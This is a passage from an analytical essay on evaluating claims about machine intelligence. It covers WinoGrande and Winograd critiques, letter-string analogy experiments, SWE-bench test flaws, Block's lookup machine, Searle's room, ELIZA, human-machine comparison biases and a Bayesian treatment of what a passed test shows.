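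In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that question-writers also put in subtler patterns without noticing. They paid online workers to write 77,000 new questions, of which 53,000 remained after other workers had checked them. They then used RoBERTa to turn most of these questions into lists of numbers and trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the lists. They discarded questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers answered correctly, then repeated the training and discarding on the rest until few such questions remained.

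One pair that Sakaguchi and colleagues discarded was about a monkey who loved to play with balls but ignored blocks because he found them exciting (or, in the other sentence, dull). A system could solve it by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey loved. They count this as a shortcut, though a person would arguably reason much the same way. Their filter removes questions that simple classifiers can answer, whatever the reason, so it may also have removed some that RoBERTa had really learned how to answer.

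On the 12,282 questions that remained, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%, but RoBERTa needed about 41,000 training questions to do so. With 640 training questions, it scored 58.6%. Training on WinoGrande also produced the 90.1% score on Levesque's sentences. The team warned that this record score might partly reflect biases in the older test.

WinoGrande also has faults. Kocijan and colleagues found a question that says a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", which the sentence has already stated. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had also lost their partner sentence, so Levesque's safeguard against one-sided clues no longer applied to them. A system had scored 91% on WinoGrande by the time they wrote, but they did not believe that common sense in machines had advanced much.

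In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained the RoBERTa system and gave it credit only when it answered both sentences of a pair correctly. Its score on Levesque's sentences fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. Some fall was inevitable, since guessing would now score 25% instead of 50%. But they used 272 sentences in 136 pairs, so the two scores imply 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair. In those 28 pairs, about a fifth of the total, the system must have given the same answer to both sentences, even though the word Levesque changed between them reversed the correct answer.

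They also deleted the two candidates from the sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The system still got both halves of a pair right 40% of the time. Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence of hidden patterns in the test and, for the trophy sentence, which appears widely on the web, possibly of memorisation. The result is less clear than it looks, because the system still had to choose between the two candidates. Given that fragment and the choice of "trophy" or "suitcase", a person could make a sensible guess from knowing what suitcases are for.

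One of their results supports the system's defenders. When they left out the sentences that Trichelair's group had flagged for obvious word associations, the score on single sentences fell only from 89.7% to 89.5%. Those associations broke Levesque's rules, but they explain almost none of the high score.

Elazar and colleagues' most ambitious claim was that the systems' progress came mostly from practice questions, and that no practical number of those could teach common sense in general. They tested six language models that had not practiced on such questions. The best solved 58% of Levesque's pairs, but none reached even the 25% expected from guessing on WinoGrande, which the researchers trusted more. Later results weaken their conclusion. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a WinoGrande score of 87.5% for GPT-4, given only a few examples of the task. Contamination might account for part of that score.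 It might also have helped GPT-3, whose training text included some of Levesque's questions, as Elazar and colleagues point out.

### The designers' verdict

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They blamed their own assumption as designers that, because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to do so too.

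They also thought the sentences covered too little. Only one schema required reasoning about what somebody knows about another person's beliefs, and almost none dealt with practical knowledge of sewing or farming. The designers had decided not to ask for explanations because they saw no clear way to grade them. Later researchers built collections of right and wrong explanations for the same sentences, and found that systems that chose the right answer often couldn't pick out the right explanation.

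This verdict is a correction, because the people who built the test said what they had expected from a system that passed it, admitted that they had been wrong, and gave reasons that others could examine. They had good grounds for saying that a high score did not require common sense as people use it. They had weaker support for saying that there was little evidence that the systems could reason with common sense consistently, because they relied partly on nonsense produced by speech transcription and vision systems, which hadn't earned the high Winograd scores. Failures by language models are more relevant, but the ones they cited came from models of about 2020, so a critic who repeats the verdict about a current model needs to cite failures by that model.

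### Letter strings and altered alphabets

Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave a large set of these puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 UCLA undergraduates. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence or removing a repeated letter, and harder versions added up to three complications, such as reversing the order or replacing letters with numbers. Lewis and Mitchell report that the students' results varied widely, but GPT-3 beat their average on most types of problem. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 appeared to have acquired an ability to reason by analogy about problems it had not been trained on. They later answered their critics with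 a new experiment.

Hodel and West doubted that the problems were new to GPT-3. Webb and his co-authors had themselves acknowledged to reviewers that a number of web pages discuss letter-string puzzles. Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet, so that it began x y l k w b, and printed it above each puzzle. They also used steps of two letters instead of one, so that x y l k changed to x y l b. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which require no new letters. The 121 University of Washington students who took the same puzzles did about as well as they had on the ordinary ones, although Webb had told Hodel and West beforehand that he expected people to find the altered puzzles much harder too.

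Lewis and Mitchell shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made up alphabets of symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against about 260 people. On the simplest puzzles, people remained accurate with the altered alphabets, while the models got sharply worse. On more complicated puzzles, people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet, so those results are weaker evidence of a difference between them. In a separate test with short stories, the order of the options affected which one the models chose as more analogous, but did not affect people's choices.

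Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, found the same weakness in GPT-4 but offered a different explanation. To use a shuffled alphabet, a solver has to find a letter's position in a list, and researchers already knew that language models were bad at counting. GPT-4 might therefore understand the analogy but fail at the counting. They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run short programs to look up positions. It then did about as well as people, who in this experiment did find steps of two harder than steps of one. GPT-4's mistakes also resembled human ones, since 46% followed some other valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors Lewis and Mitchell had reported.

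This was a good way to answer the criticism because it named a cause for the failure and removed it. But Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer, whereas the version with programs usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that their models could usually name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, which is much of what the simplest puzzles require, so trouble with counting may not explain the whole drop.

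The critics showed that GPT-3's success did not extend to puzzles that people found only slightly harder, which makes the 2023 result weaker evidence of a general ability than it first seemed. But Webb and colleagues showed that failing the altered puzzles was not good evidence that GPT-4 lacked the ability. Nobody in this exchange tested models trained to reason at length before answering, which Lewis and Mitchell left for later work. The exchange's scores are therefore a poor guide to today's systems.

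### Tests that reject correct answers

Failures need checking as carefully as successes. Kocijan and colleagues describe a Winograd program from 2019 that solved 84% of the sentences when a person prepared its input and background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when other software processed the sentences. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the program reasoned badly, when the problem was in preparing the sentences for it.

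Sometimes a test marks correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, in which a model has to change the code and automatic tests check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. A critic who cited those failures as proof of what models couldn't do would have been blaming the models for mistakes in the test. The share of faulty problems is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, since OpenAI audited the ones it had most reason to suspect.

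The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Branford and Kraft describe a related suspicion, that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the benchmark's problems, which would have much the same effect as memorising them. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but these errors don't simply cancel out. If a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that has memorised that solution will pass, while a more able model that works out a different one will fail.

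### What a critic has to show

Critics sometimes carelessly say "the test never measured common sense" when they mean that nobody has shown that it did. The weaker claim is often true, because many benchmarks come without such evidence, and a critic can make it without running an experiment. Whoever cites the score then has to supply the missing evidence, but the critic hasn't given any reason to think that the machine lacks common sense.

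A critic who says a machine got its score through a shortcut, rather than the ability being tested, has to identify the shortcut and show that the machine depended on it. The 37 flawed Winograd sentences show that the existence of a shortcut isn't enough. Better evidence is a change to the test that removes the shortcut and lowers the machine's score but not people's. The critic should then check whether the change added a new difficulty, as shuffling the alphabet may have done by making the models count.

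The claim that the test "never" measured common sense covers every system that has taken it. In 2016 researchers probably did learn something from the pronoun questions, because programs that lacked common sense scored near chance on questions that people found easy. The mistake was to infer from a high score that a program had the ability. A test can be fairly good at detecting that an ability is missing and still be poor at showing that a machine has it. A critic who means only that should say so, and should be ready to admit having relied on the test while machines were failing it.

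A critic who goes further and says that the machine lacks the ability has to show that the same machine fails at tasks outside the test that require the ability, and that it has no other reason to fail at them. Likewise, someone who says that a score of 90% demonstrates common sense should be able to name other tasks that the machine will succeed at because it has common sense, and let other people try it on them.

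## Deciding whether the machine's method counts against it

Even when a machine passes a sound test, with no leaked questions or shortcuts, a critic may still object that it reached the right answers in the wrong way. People make the same complaint about each other. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second in one game and first in the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so they are really playing each other. His play is brilliant, but once we know that he is using a trick he got from a comic book, it is no evidence of his talent for chess. Discounting his results doesn't move the goalposts, because we always knew that good results can mislead us about the person who gets them.

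The hard part is deciding which methods are like Jones's.

### A machine that looks everything up

Block's main example is a machine that holds typed conversations. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and record the list on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

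The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. He concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, and not only on what it says or would have said in answer to other questions. Anyone who accepts this has to give up the idea that passing the Turing test is sufficient for intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, doesn't accept Block's conclusion. He thinks the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

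Nobody could build this machine, because there are too many possible conversations to store. By a rough and partly arbitrary estimate that Block discusses, there are about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block's argument doesn't require the machine to be buildable, because he was attacking a definition, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But no real machine contains his tape, so a critic can't conclude from the example that a chatbot has the intelligence of a toaster.

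In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that nobody can infer how a machine solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. He is right as a matter of logic, since a method that works only on the test and a general method could both pass. But successes can make some methods very unlikely. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would need about 10^20 entries. If a program reliably adds such pairs when a tester picks them at random, it isn't looking up the sums, which is the method that would count most against it. We still don't know what method it does use.

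Block also argues that a difference in method alone doesn't count against a machine's intelligence. He imagines that we meet Martians who talk and act just as we do. We trade with them, enjoy their movies and write for their journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. To conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent would, in his words, be "crude human chauvinism".

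Block says the machine with the tape isn't intelligent because its processing lacks a certain "richness", which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He admits that he can't say much more. He didn't need to, just as we don't need a better definition of life to reject one that makes paper clips alive. But a critic who wants to use Block's argument against a particular chatbot has to explain what richness is and show that the chatbot lacks it.

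### Searle's room

John Searle's objection, published in 1980, applies to every program, however rich its processing. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching symbols with other symbols and passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find good, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argues that a computer running a program is in the man's position, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

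The main reply is that the man is only one part of the system. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. If anything in the room understands, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this puts the whole system inside the man, who needn't be aware of what it understands.

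By this stage both sides rely heavily on intuitions about a situation nobody has been in. Block, who had used similar examples himself, reported a warning from the philosopher William Lycan. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside somebody's brain, you would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block agreed that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. Unlike Searle, he also thought that some systems made of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent.

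Whether or not Searle is right, his Chinese room argument is little help in judging a test result. He stipulates that the room's answers are good, so how well a machine answers is not evidence for or against his view. A critic who shares that view shouldn't cite a chatbot's mistakes as confirmation unless they would also count its successes as evidence against it.

### Explaining and explaining away

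Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that a program that dazzles people tends to seem less intelligent once somebody explains its workings in plain language. Its "magic crumbles away", and it turns out to be a collection of procedures, each easy to follow. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA, the chatbot he had written at MIT, in this way, and thought few programs needed it more.

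ELIZA looks for a keyword in what the user types, fits the sentence to a template and rearranges the pieces. Weizenbaum compares it to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule works whatever comes after "I am", so a program using it would respond to "I am the square root of two" in the same way.

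Weizenbaum's explanation showed his readers that ELIZA consists of simple procedures, and that these procedures ignore the meaning of nearly everything the user types. Ignoring meaning is a good reason to stop calling ELIZA intelligent, but consisting of simple procedures is not, because, as Minsky had already warned, people would fail the same test once scientists understood the brain.

Someone might reply that the way people work can't count against their intelligence, because the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads. Block considered this when he asked what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine with the tape. He wasn't sure, but thought he might have to call the machine intelligent. On that view, learning how people work could never show that they don't think, although it might show that some machine does.

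Explaining how a program works doesn't always weaken its effect on people. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that many users still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum told them how it worked and that it understood nothing. His secretary had watched him build it over many months, yet she insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Whether the effect survives an explanation seems to depend a good deal on the audience, which makes it poor evidence about the program.

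### What a good objection to method contains

An objection to a machine's method is strong if the critic specifies the process the task requires, could have raised the objection before the result was known, and can use it to predict specific failures.

Pointing out that a machine lacks a process people use isn't enough to count against its method, since the machine may not need that process. For example, earlier researchers had suggested that a system needs feedback for visual reasoning, meaning signals that travel from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) present a case study which found that feedback might not be necessary. The critic needn't have published the objection in advance, as long as the reason for it doesn't depend on the machine's having won. For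 example, we could have explained what was wrong with Jones's way of playing chess before he sat down to play.

Predicted failures matter most because other people can use them to test whether the critic is right. A critic who objects that "it's made of silicon" has predicted no failure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that if we include the physical material in the definition of an ability, machines lack the ability by definition and there is nothing left to investigate. Even Block's machine will predictably run out of replies after an hour, because its programmers prepared only for a conversation of that length.

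### "It's just brute force"

Some complaints about brute force are easy to justify. Roitblat uses an old puzzle about a checkerboard with 64 squares, half red and half black. Two red squares at opposite corners are removed, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try one arrangement after another. But every domino has to cover one red and one black square, and there are now 30 red squares and 32 black ones, so it can't be done. Anyone who notices this can immediately give the same answer for a much larger board, where a program that tries arrangements has to start again and may never finish. The critic can therefore say that the program lacks this insight about colours and will struggle on larger boards because of it.

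McCarthy's complaint about Deep Blue was of this kind, since he named the techniques the programmers had dropped and described a wider board on which he expected such programs to do badly. Many people who call a result "just brute force" say nothing so definite, and the phrase covers a wide range of methods. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, discusses the claim that programmers could reduce checkers to calculation but not chess. He accepts 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 in checkers. A program that considers every sequence six moves deep, counting both players' moves, therefore has to examine 30^6 sequences in chess, or 729 million, and 7^6 in checkers, or about 118,000. The difference is very large, but nobody can say at which number calculation becomes brute force.

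Whether the method counts against the machine also depends on what its success is supposed to prove. If somebody claims only that a program plays checkers well, its method is no objection. Papert thought a famous checkers program by Arthur Samuel was valuable because it made no attempt to imitate human thinking. It showed that a very simple procedure can sometimes get the same results as a mind that seems to work by intuition. The complaint about brute force becomes relevant when somebody claims that a program that wins at a board game must also be able to reason about other things.

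### "It only predicts the next word"

A typical language model learns by receiving a sequence of words and trying to predict the next one, as Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language*. This describes the training task but not what happens inside the model when it performs the task. Suppose a text reads "48,517 plus 20,366 equals". A model could predict the next word by recalling that it had seen this sum, guessing a number of about the right size, or adding the two numbers.

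Research on small networks shows that the difference is real and that researchers can investigate it. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They looked inside the networks and found that one could contain a general procedure for adding and a set of memorised answers at the same time. The memorised answers interfered with the general procedure and lowered the score on new sums, until further training removed them. The result shows that a training task doesn't determine the method a network ends up with. These networks did only one kind of sum, though, so we can't infer from the result how a chatbot answers a medical question.

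The slogan is also incomplete as a description of recent models. Developers now train reasoning models further by rewarding answers that can be checked, for instance in mathematics, but the models still produce their text a piece at a time.

A critic can turn the slogan into a proper objection by saying what a next-word predictor won't be able to do, as Roitblat does. He holds that current models treat every problem as one of learning patterns in language. He allows that they can repeat the trick with the checkerboard colours, because people have explained it on the web, but predicts that they won't solve problems that require an insight nobody has yet written down. To his credit, this is a risky claim, because a single checked proof that required a new idea would count heavily against it if a model found the proof without being led there.

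Researchers have already run tests like this on Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million choices that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models that specialists designed for those tasks. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that Centaur doesn't arrive at these choices as people do. The paper cites studies in which Centaur's choices stopped matching people's after slight changes of wording that altered what the task meant to people. In other studies, researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, and Centaur often still fit the original choices, although a person who had understood the instructions would have changed their answers. This is good evidence that Centaur was relying on something other than an understanding of the instructions, whatever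 one thinks of next-word prediction. A critic of another model has to run the tests again on that model, because these results are evidence only about Centaur.

Richardson and colleagues also make a more ambitious objection. They think intelligence is a process of attempting, failing and revising, and they list seven features of it, including returning to the same material over time, tolerating uncertainty and deciding which problems are worth working on. They can't have designed the list merely to keep machines out, because they don't require a machine to use the same algorithm as a brain, and they find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest site. In their view, current AI agents have some of these features, only appear to have others, and never frame the problem they are solving.

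A mathematician who sees a proof immediately goes through much less of the process on this list than one who struggles for a month, but we don't usually think the first is less intelligent. Richardson and colleagues could answer that years of earlier struggle made the quick insight possible. But they also say that one kind of machine learning follows the same loop, and training a language model involves an enormous number of attempts and corrections. If a person's past efforts count towards a later easy success, Richardson and colleagues need to explain why a machine's training doesn't.

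### Holding people to the same rules

Linguists and psychologists distinguish performance, what somebody does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with two students. One cheats and gets a good mark without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but fails because of nerves. They complain that researchers who study language models almost always have the first student in mind, and so look for reasons to discount a model's successes but take its failures at face value.

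Millière and Rathkopf name two forms of this bias. Auxiliary oversight is assuming that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. Mechanistic chauvinism is assuming that a model that matches or beats people lacks real competence if it uses a different strategy, which is the mistake we would make about Block's Martians. Auxiliary oversight is probably more common, and harder to notice in a given case.

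A tester who wants to know whether a model follows the rules of English grammar can ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that the second often gave better results. Judging sentences on request is a separate skill from following the rules, and many people who speak English well would do badly if asked to explain its grammar.

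Lack of time to work can also hide an ability. An experimental model called Huginn had to fill a gap in a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was "too big". At first it favoured "jars". When researchers gave the same model the same question but let it run through more internal steps before answering, it switched to "glow sticks". We would likewise credit a student with the ability to do a sum if they can't do it in their head but get it right on paper.

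The clearest case of unequal treatment concerns nested sentences, such as "The actors that the teacher that the dogs chase admires are tired." To get the verbs right, a reader has to remember that the dogs chase, the teacher admires and the actors are tired. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models on difficult nested sentences. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, repeated the comparison in 2023 and put a few examples before each question to give the models something like the preparation people had. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

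Lampinen's result removes the evidence that these models lacked the ability. It doesn't show that they handle such sentences as people do, and there is no direct comparison for the deepest sentences because nobody had tested people on them. Still, a few examples were enough to reverse the conclusion. Reports that people beat a machine should state what each was told beforehand.

The same goes for anyone who reports that a machine beat people. Roitblat describes a 2024 study of medical diagnosis that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could consult the model. The researchers had spent significant time improving the instructions for the model working alone, while the doctors who used it wrote theirs in a few minutes, without training. Roitblat concludes that the difference between the groups came from the instructions rather than the model. Confirming this would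 require testing the doctors with the better instructions. But calling the result the model's "standalone performance" was certainly misleading, because people had worked hard to produce it.

### Comparing machines with people who don't exist

Some critics overrate people by comparing the machine with an ideal human being. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for defining mental abilities in terms of what humans do while exaggerating how well humans do it. A standard set this way may exclude every animal and machine, and it might also exclude many people if they were tested.

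Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had called this exaggeration the "superhuman human fallacy" in 1968. He was criticising Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the same university who argued that digital computers could never perform certain kinds of intelligent activity. One of Dreyfus's examples was betting on horses, where a bettor may need to consider not only a horse's form but also whether it is allergic to goldenrod or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine can't examine an unlimited number of such factors, and if it leaves some out, Dreyfus wrote, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert replied that any person will too, since people at the races don't check every factor either. In Papert's view, Dreyfus used "intelligence" to mean something infallible when he argued that machines couldn't have it, and something ordinary when he criticised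 existing machines.

Papert's memo is a polemic. He had arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, and he reports with satisfaction that Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He protested afterwards that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction, and that may well be true. Papert then asked whether Dreyfus's larger claim, that digital computers can't behave intelligently, also described only the current state of affairs. If so, no future machine could refute it. Otherwise, Dreyfus had to say whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development and, if not, why ordinary good chess wasn't enough.

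The remedy is to give people the same test under the same conditions and use their actual scores for comparison. Block noticed that his machine with the tape would converse far better than most people. Real people misread questions, get bored and talk without listening, and in a long enough test some would mostly complain about the test. A critic who faults a chatbot for contradicting itself after three hours should find out how many people would do the same.

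People's knowledge of their own methods also needs checking. Richardson and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out is often a poor guide to the computation that produced its answer, which is a good reason not to accept it as proof of how the model worked. But Papert pointed out that our impressions of our own minds also tell us little about the mechanisms of our brains. When he looked at a clear blue sky, nothing he saw hinted at the separate cells of his retina. If an unreliable account of one's own reasoning meant that no reasoning had taken place, we would have to conclude that people don't reason either.

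### Making excuses for the machine

Anthropomorphism, the habit of crediting machines with human qualities without enough evidence, deserves the same suspicion. Weizenbaum understood how it works because he had designed ELIZA to benefit from it. He chose to imitate a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and credited the program with knowledge and insight they had supplied themselves.

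An enthusiast can do something similar with the distinction between performance and competence. Whenever a model fails, they can say that the wording was confusing, that the model needed more time or that the tester gave it too few examples. Any of these may be true, but an enthusiast who can always find another excuse will dismiss every failure, just as the most stubborn critic dismisses every success. An excuse should meet the same conditions as an objection to method. The defender has to name what got in the way, and the model should succeed once the tester removes it. Lampinen's examples and Huginn's extra steps met these conditions. The help also mustn't solve the task for the model. A few sample sentences are fair preparation for a grammar test, but a hint shouldn't give away the idea behind the checkerboard puzzle, because finding that idea is what the puzzle tests.

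Looking inside the model can settle some of these disputes, but it gives enthusiasts another chance to see what they hope to see. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a pattern in a large network that seems to correspond to some ability, even though the network hardly uses that pattern. Someone who claims to have found the part of a model that does the reasoning should therefore disrupt that part and check that the model's reasoning gets worse.

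## Working out how far a pass should change one's mind

When a machine passes a test we expected it to fail, we may have been wrong about the machine or about the test. People arguing in public usually choose one explanation, with enthusiasts crediting the machine and critics blaming the test. Under probability theory, we should normally revise our views of both, and we can work out by how much.

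### The Duhem–Quine problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment can test a hypothesis in isolation. An astronomer who predicts where a planet will appear relies on a theory of gravity, a list of the other bodies that pull on the planet and an account of how telescopes work. If the planet turns up somewhere else, at least one of these is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". Gershman (2018) traces the problem in *How to never be wrong* from Duhem to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in 1951 that evidence tests all our beliefs together.

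Someone who expects a machine to fail a test of common sense believes that the machine lacks common sense and that a machine without it can't pass. Philosophers would call the second belief an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that connects a main belief with something we can observe. A pass is evidence against the two beliefs taken together, but it doesn't show which one to give up. The same difficulty arises when two tests disagree. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites contradictory results on two similar benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, and infers that at least one of them measures the intended ability poorly, though the contradiction alone can't show which.

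Blaming an auxiliary hypothesis can lead to discoveries. In 1845 the astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out that an unseen planet would explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Observers found Neptune the next year, and Newton's theory of gravity survived. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it. Le Verrier's reasoning was much the same both times, so astronomers had to look for each planet to find out whether it existed. A critic who responds to a surprising pass by supposing that the answers leaked should likewise look for evidence of the leak.

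### One pass, with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a machine either has some ability or lacks it. A machine with the ability passes the test with probability 0.9. A machine without it passes with probability 0.05 if the test is valid and 0.6 if the test is flawed, perhaps because it contains shortcuts. Before seeing the result, everyone thinks the test is valid with probability 0.7, whether or not the machine has the ability.

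An unable machine's overall chance of passing is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215. An able machine's chance is 0.9, about 4.2 times as high. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, a pass multiplies the odds that the machine is able by about 4.2.

A reader who gives the machine a 20% chance of having the ability starts with odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. After the pass, the odds are about 1.05, a probability of 51%. Imagining 1,000 such situations and counting them may be easier.

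| Situation | Number | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Able machine, valid test | 140 | 126 |
| Able machine, flawed test | 60 | 54 |
| Unable machine, valid test | 560 | 28 |
| Unable machine, flawed test | 240 | 144 |
| Total | 1,000 | 352 |

Of the 352 passes, 180 come from able machines, which gives the 51%. Only 154 of the 352 come from valid tests, so a pass should lower the reader's trust in the test from 70% to 44%, even as it raises their confidence that the machine is able.

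The same steps give different results for people who start from a different probability. The table adds a sceptic who starts at 2% and an enthusiast who starts at 90%.

| | Belief in the ability before | After | Trust in the test before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2% | 8% | 70% | 21% |
| Reader | 20% | 51% | 70% | 44% |
| Enthusiast | 90% | 97% | 70% | 69% |

These three people agreed about the test until the machine passed it. Afterwards the sceptic thinks the test is probably flawed, while the enthusiast sees hardly any new reason to check it. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, so someone can honestly and sensibly trust a test less after a machine passes it. But it would be false for this sceptic to say they had never trusted it.

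It is easy to count the same evidence twice here. After the pass lowers their trust in the test to 21%, the sceptic might use that lower figure to work out what the pass was worth, and so move from 2% to only about 4%. This is a mistake because the calculation that gave 8% already allowed for the chance that the test was flawed. People who say that the machine's pass proves the test is bad, and that the pass therefore means nothing, are making an extreme version of this mistake.

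A failure would also have told us something. In the reader's 1,000 situations there are 648 failures, and only 20 of them come from able machines, so a failure would have taken the reader from 20% down to 3%. A critic who would have cited the failure therefore has to give the pass some weight, though not necessarily as much. With these numbers a failure divides the odds by nearly eight, while a pass multiplies them by only about four, because a flaw helps unable machines to pass and doesn't make able ones fail. (A test that rejects correct answers would have the opposite effect.)

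Gershman describes an experiment in which people had to make a similar allowance. They played prospectors choosing between two mines. In one version, a friendly tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold, so finding gold was weaker evidence about the mine than finding rocks. In another, a bandit sometimes put rocks in the mine instead. People learned more from bad results in the tycoon version than in the bandit version, as they should have, although they leaned towards optimism overall.

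### When it is rational to protect a belief

The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), argued that the usual Bayesian answer to Duhem's problem begs the question against people who think it has no answer. He proposed another. Gershman gives Strevens's result as a formula, in which h is the main belief and a is the auxiliary hypothesis:

P(h after the evidence) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) ÷ (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

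Here h would be "this machine lacks the ability" and a would be "no machine without the ability can pass this test". For the sceptic, P(h) is 0.98 and P(a given h) is 0.7, so the probability of h after a pass is 0.294 ÷ 0.314, or about 94%. That leaves a 6% chance that the machine has the ability, close to the 8% in the table. For the reader, the formula gives 45%, compared with 51% in the table. The figures differ mainly because the formula assumes that the evidence matters only by ruling out h and a together. In the invented example, a pass is slightly stronger evidence of the ability than the formula assumes, since able machines pass more often than unable ones even when the test is flawed.

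According to the formula, evidence always lowers the main belief somewhat, provided the auxiliary hypothesis had any chance of being true. The belief falls least when a person was very sure of it and much less sure of the auxiliary. Gershman argues that such resistance needn't come from wishful thinking, because a perfectly rational person with those starting beliefs would resist too. He doesn't deny that motivated reasoning exists, and he says nobody has yet settled whether people are rational in this way.

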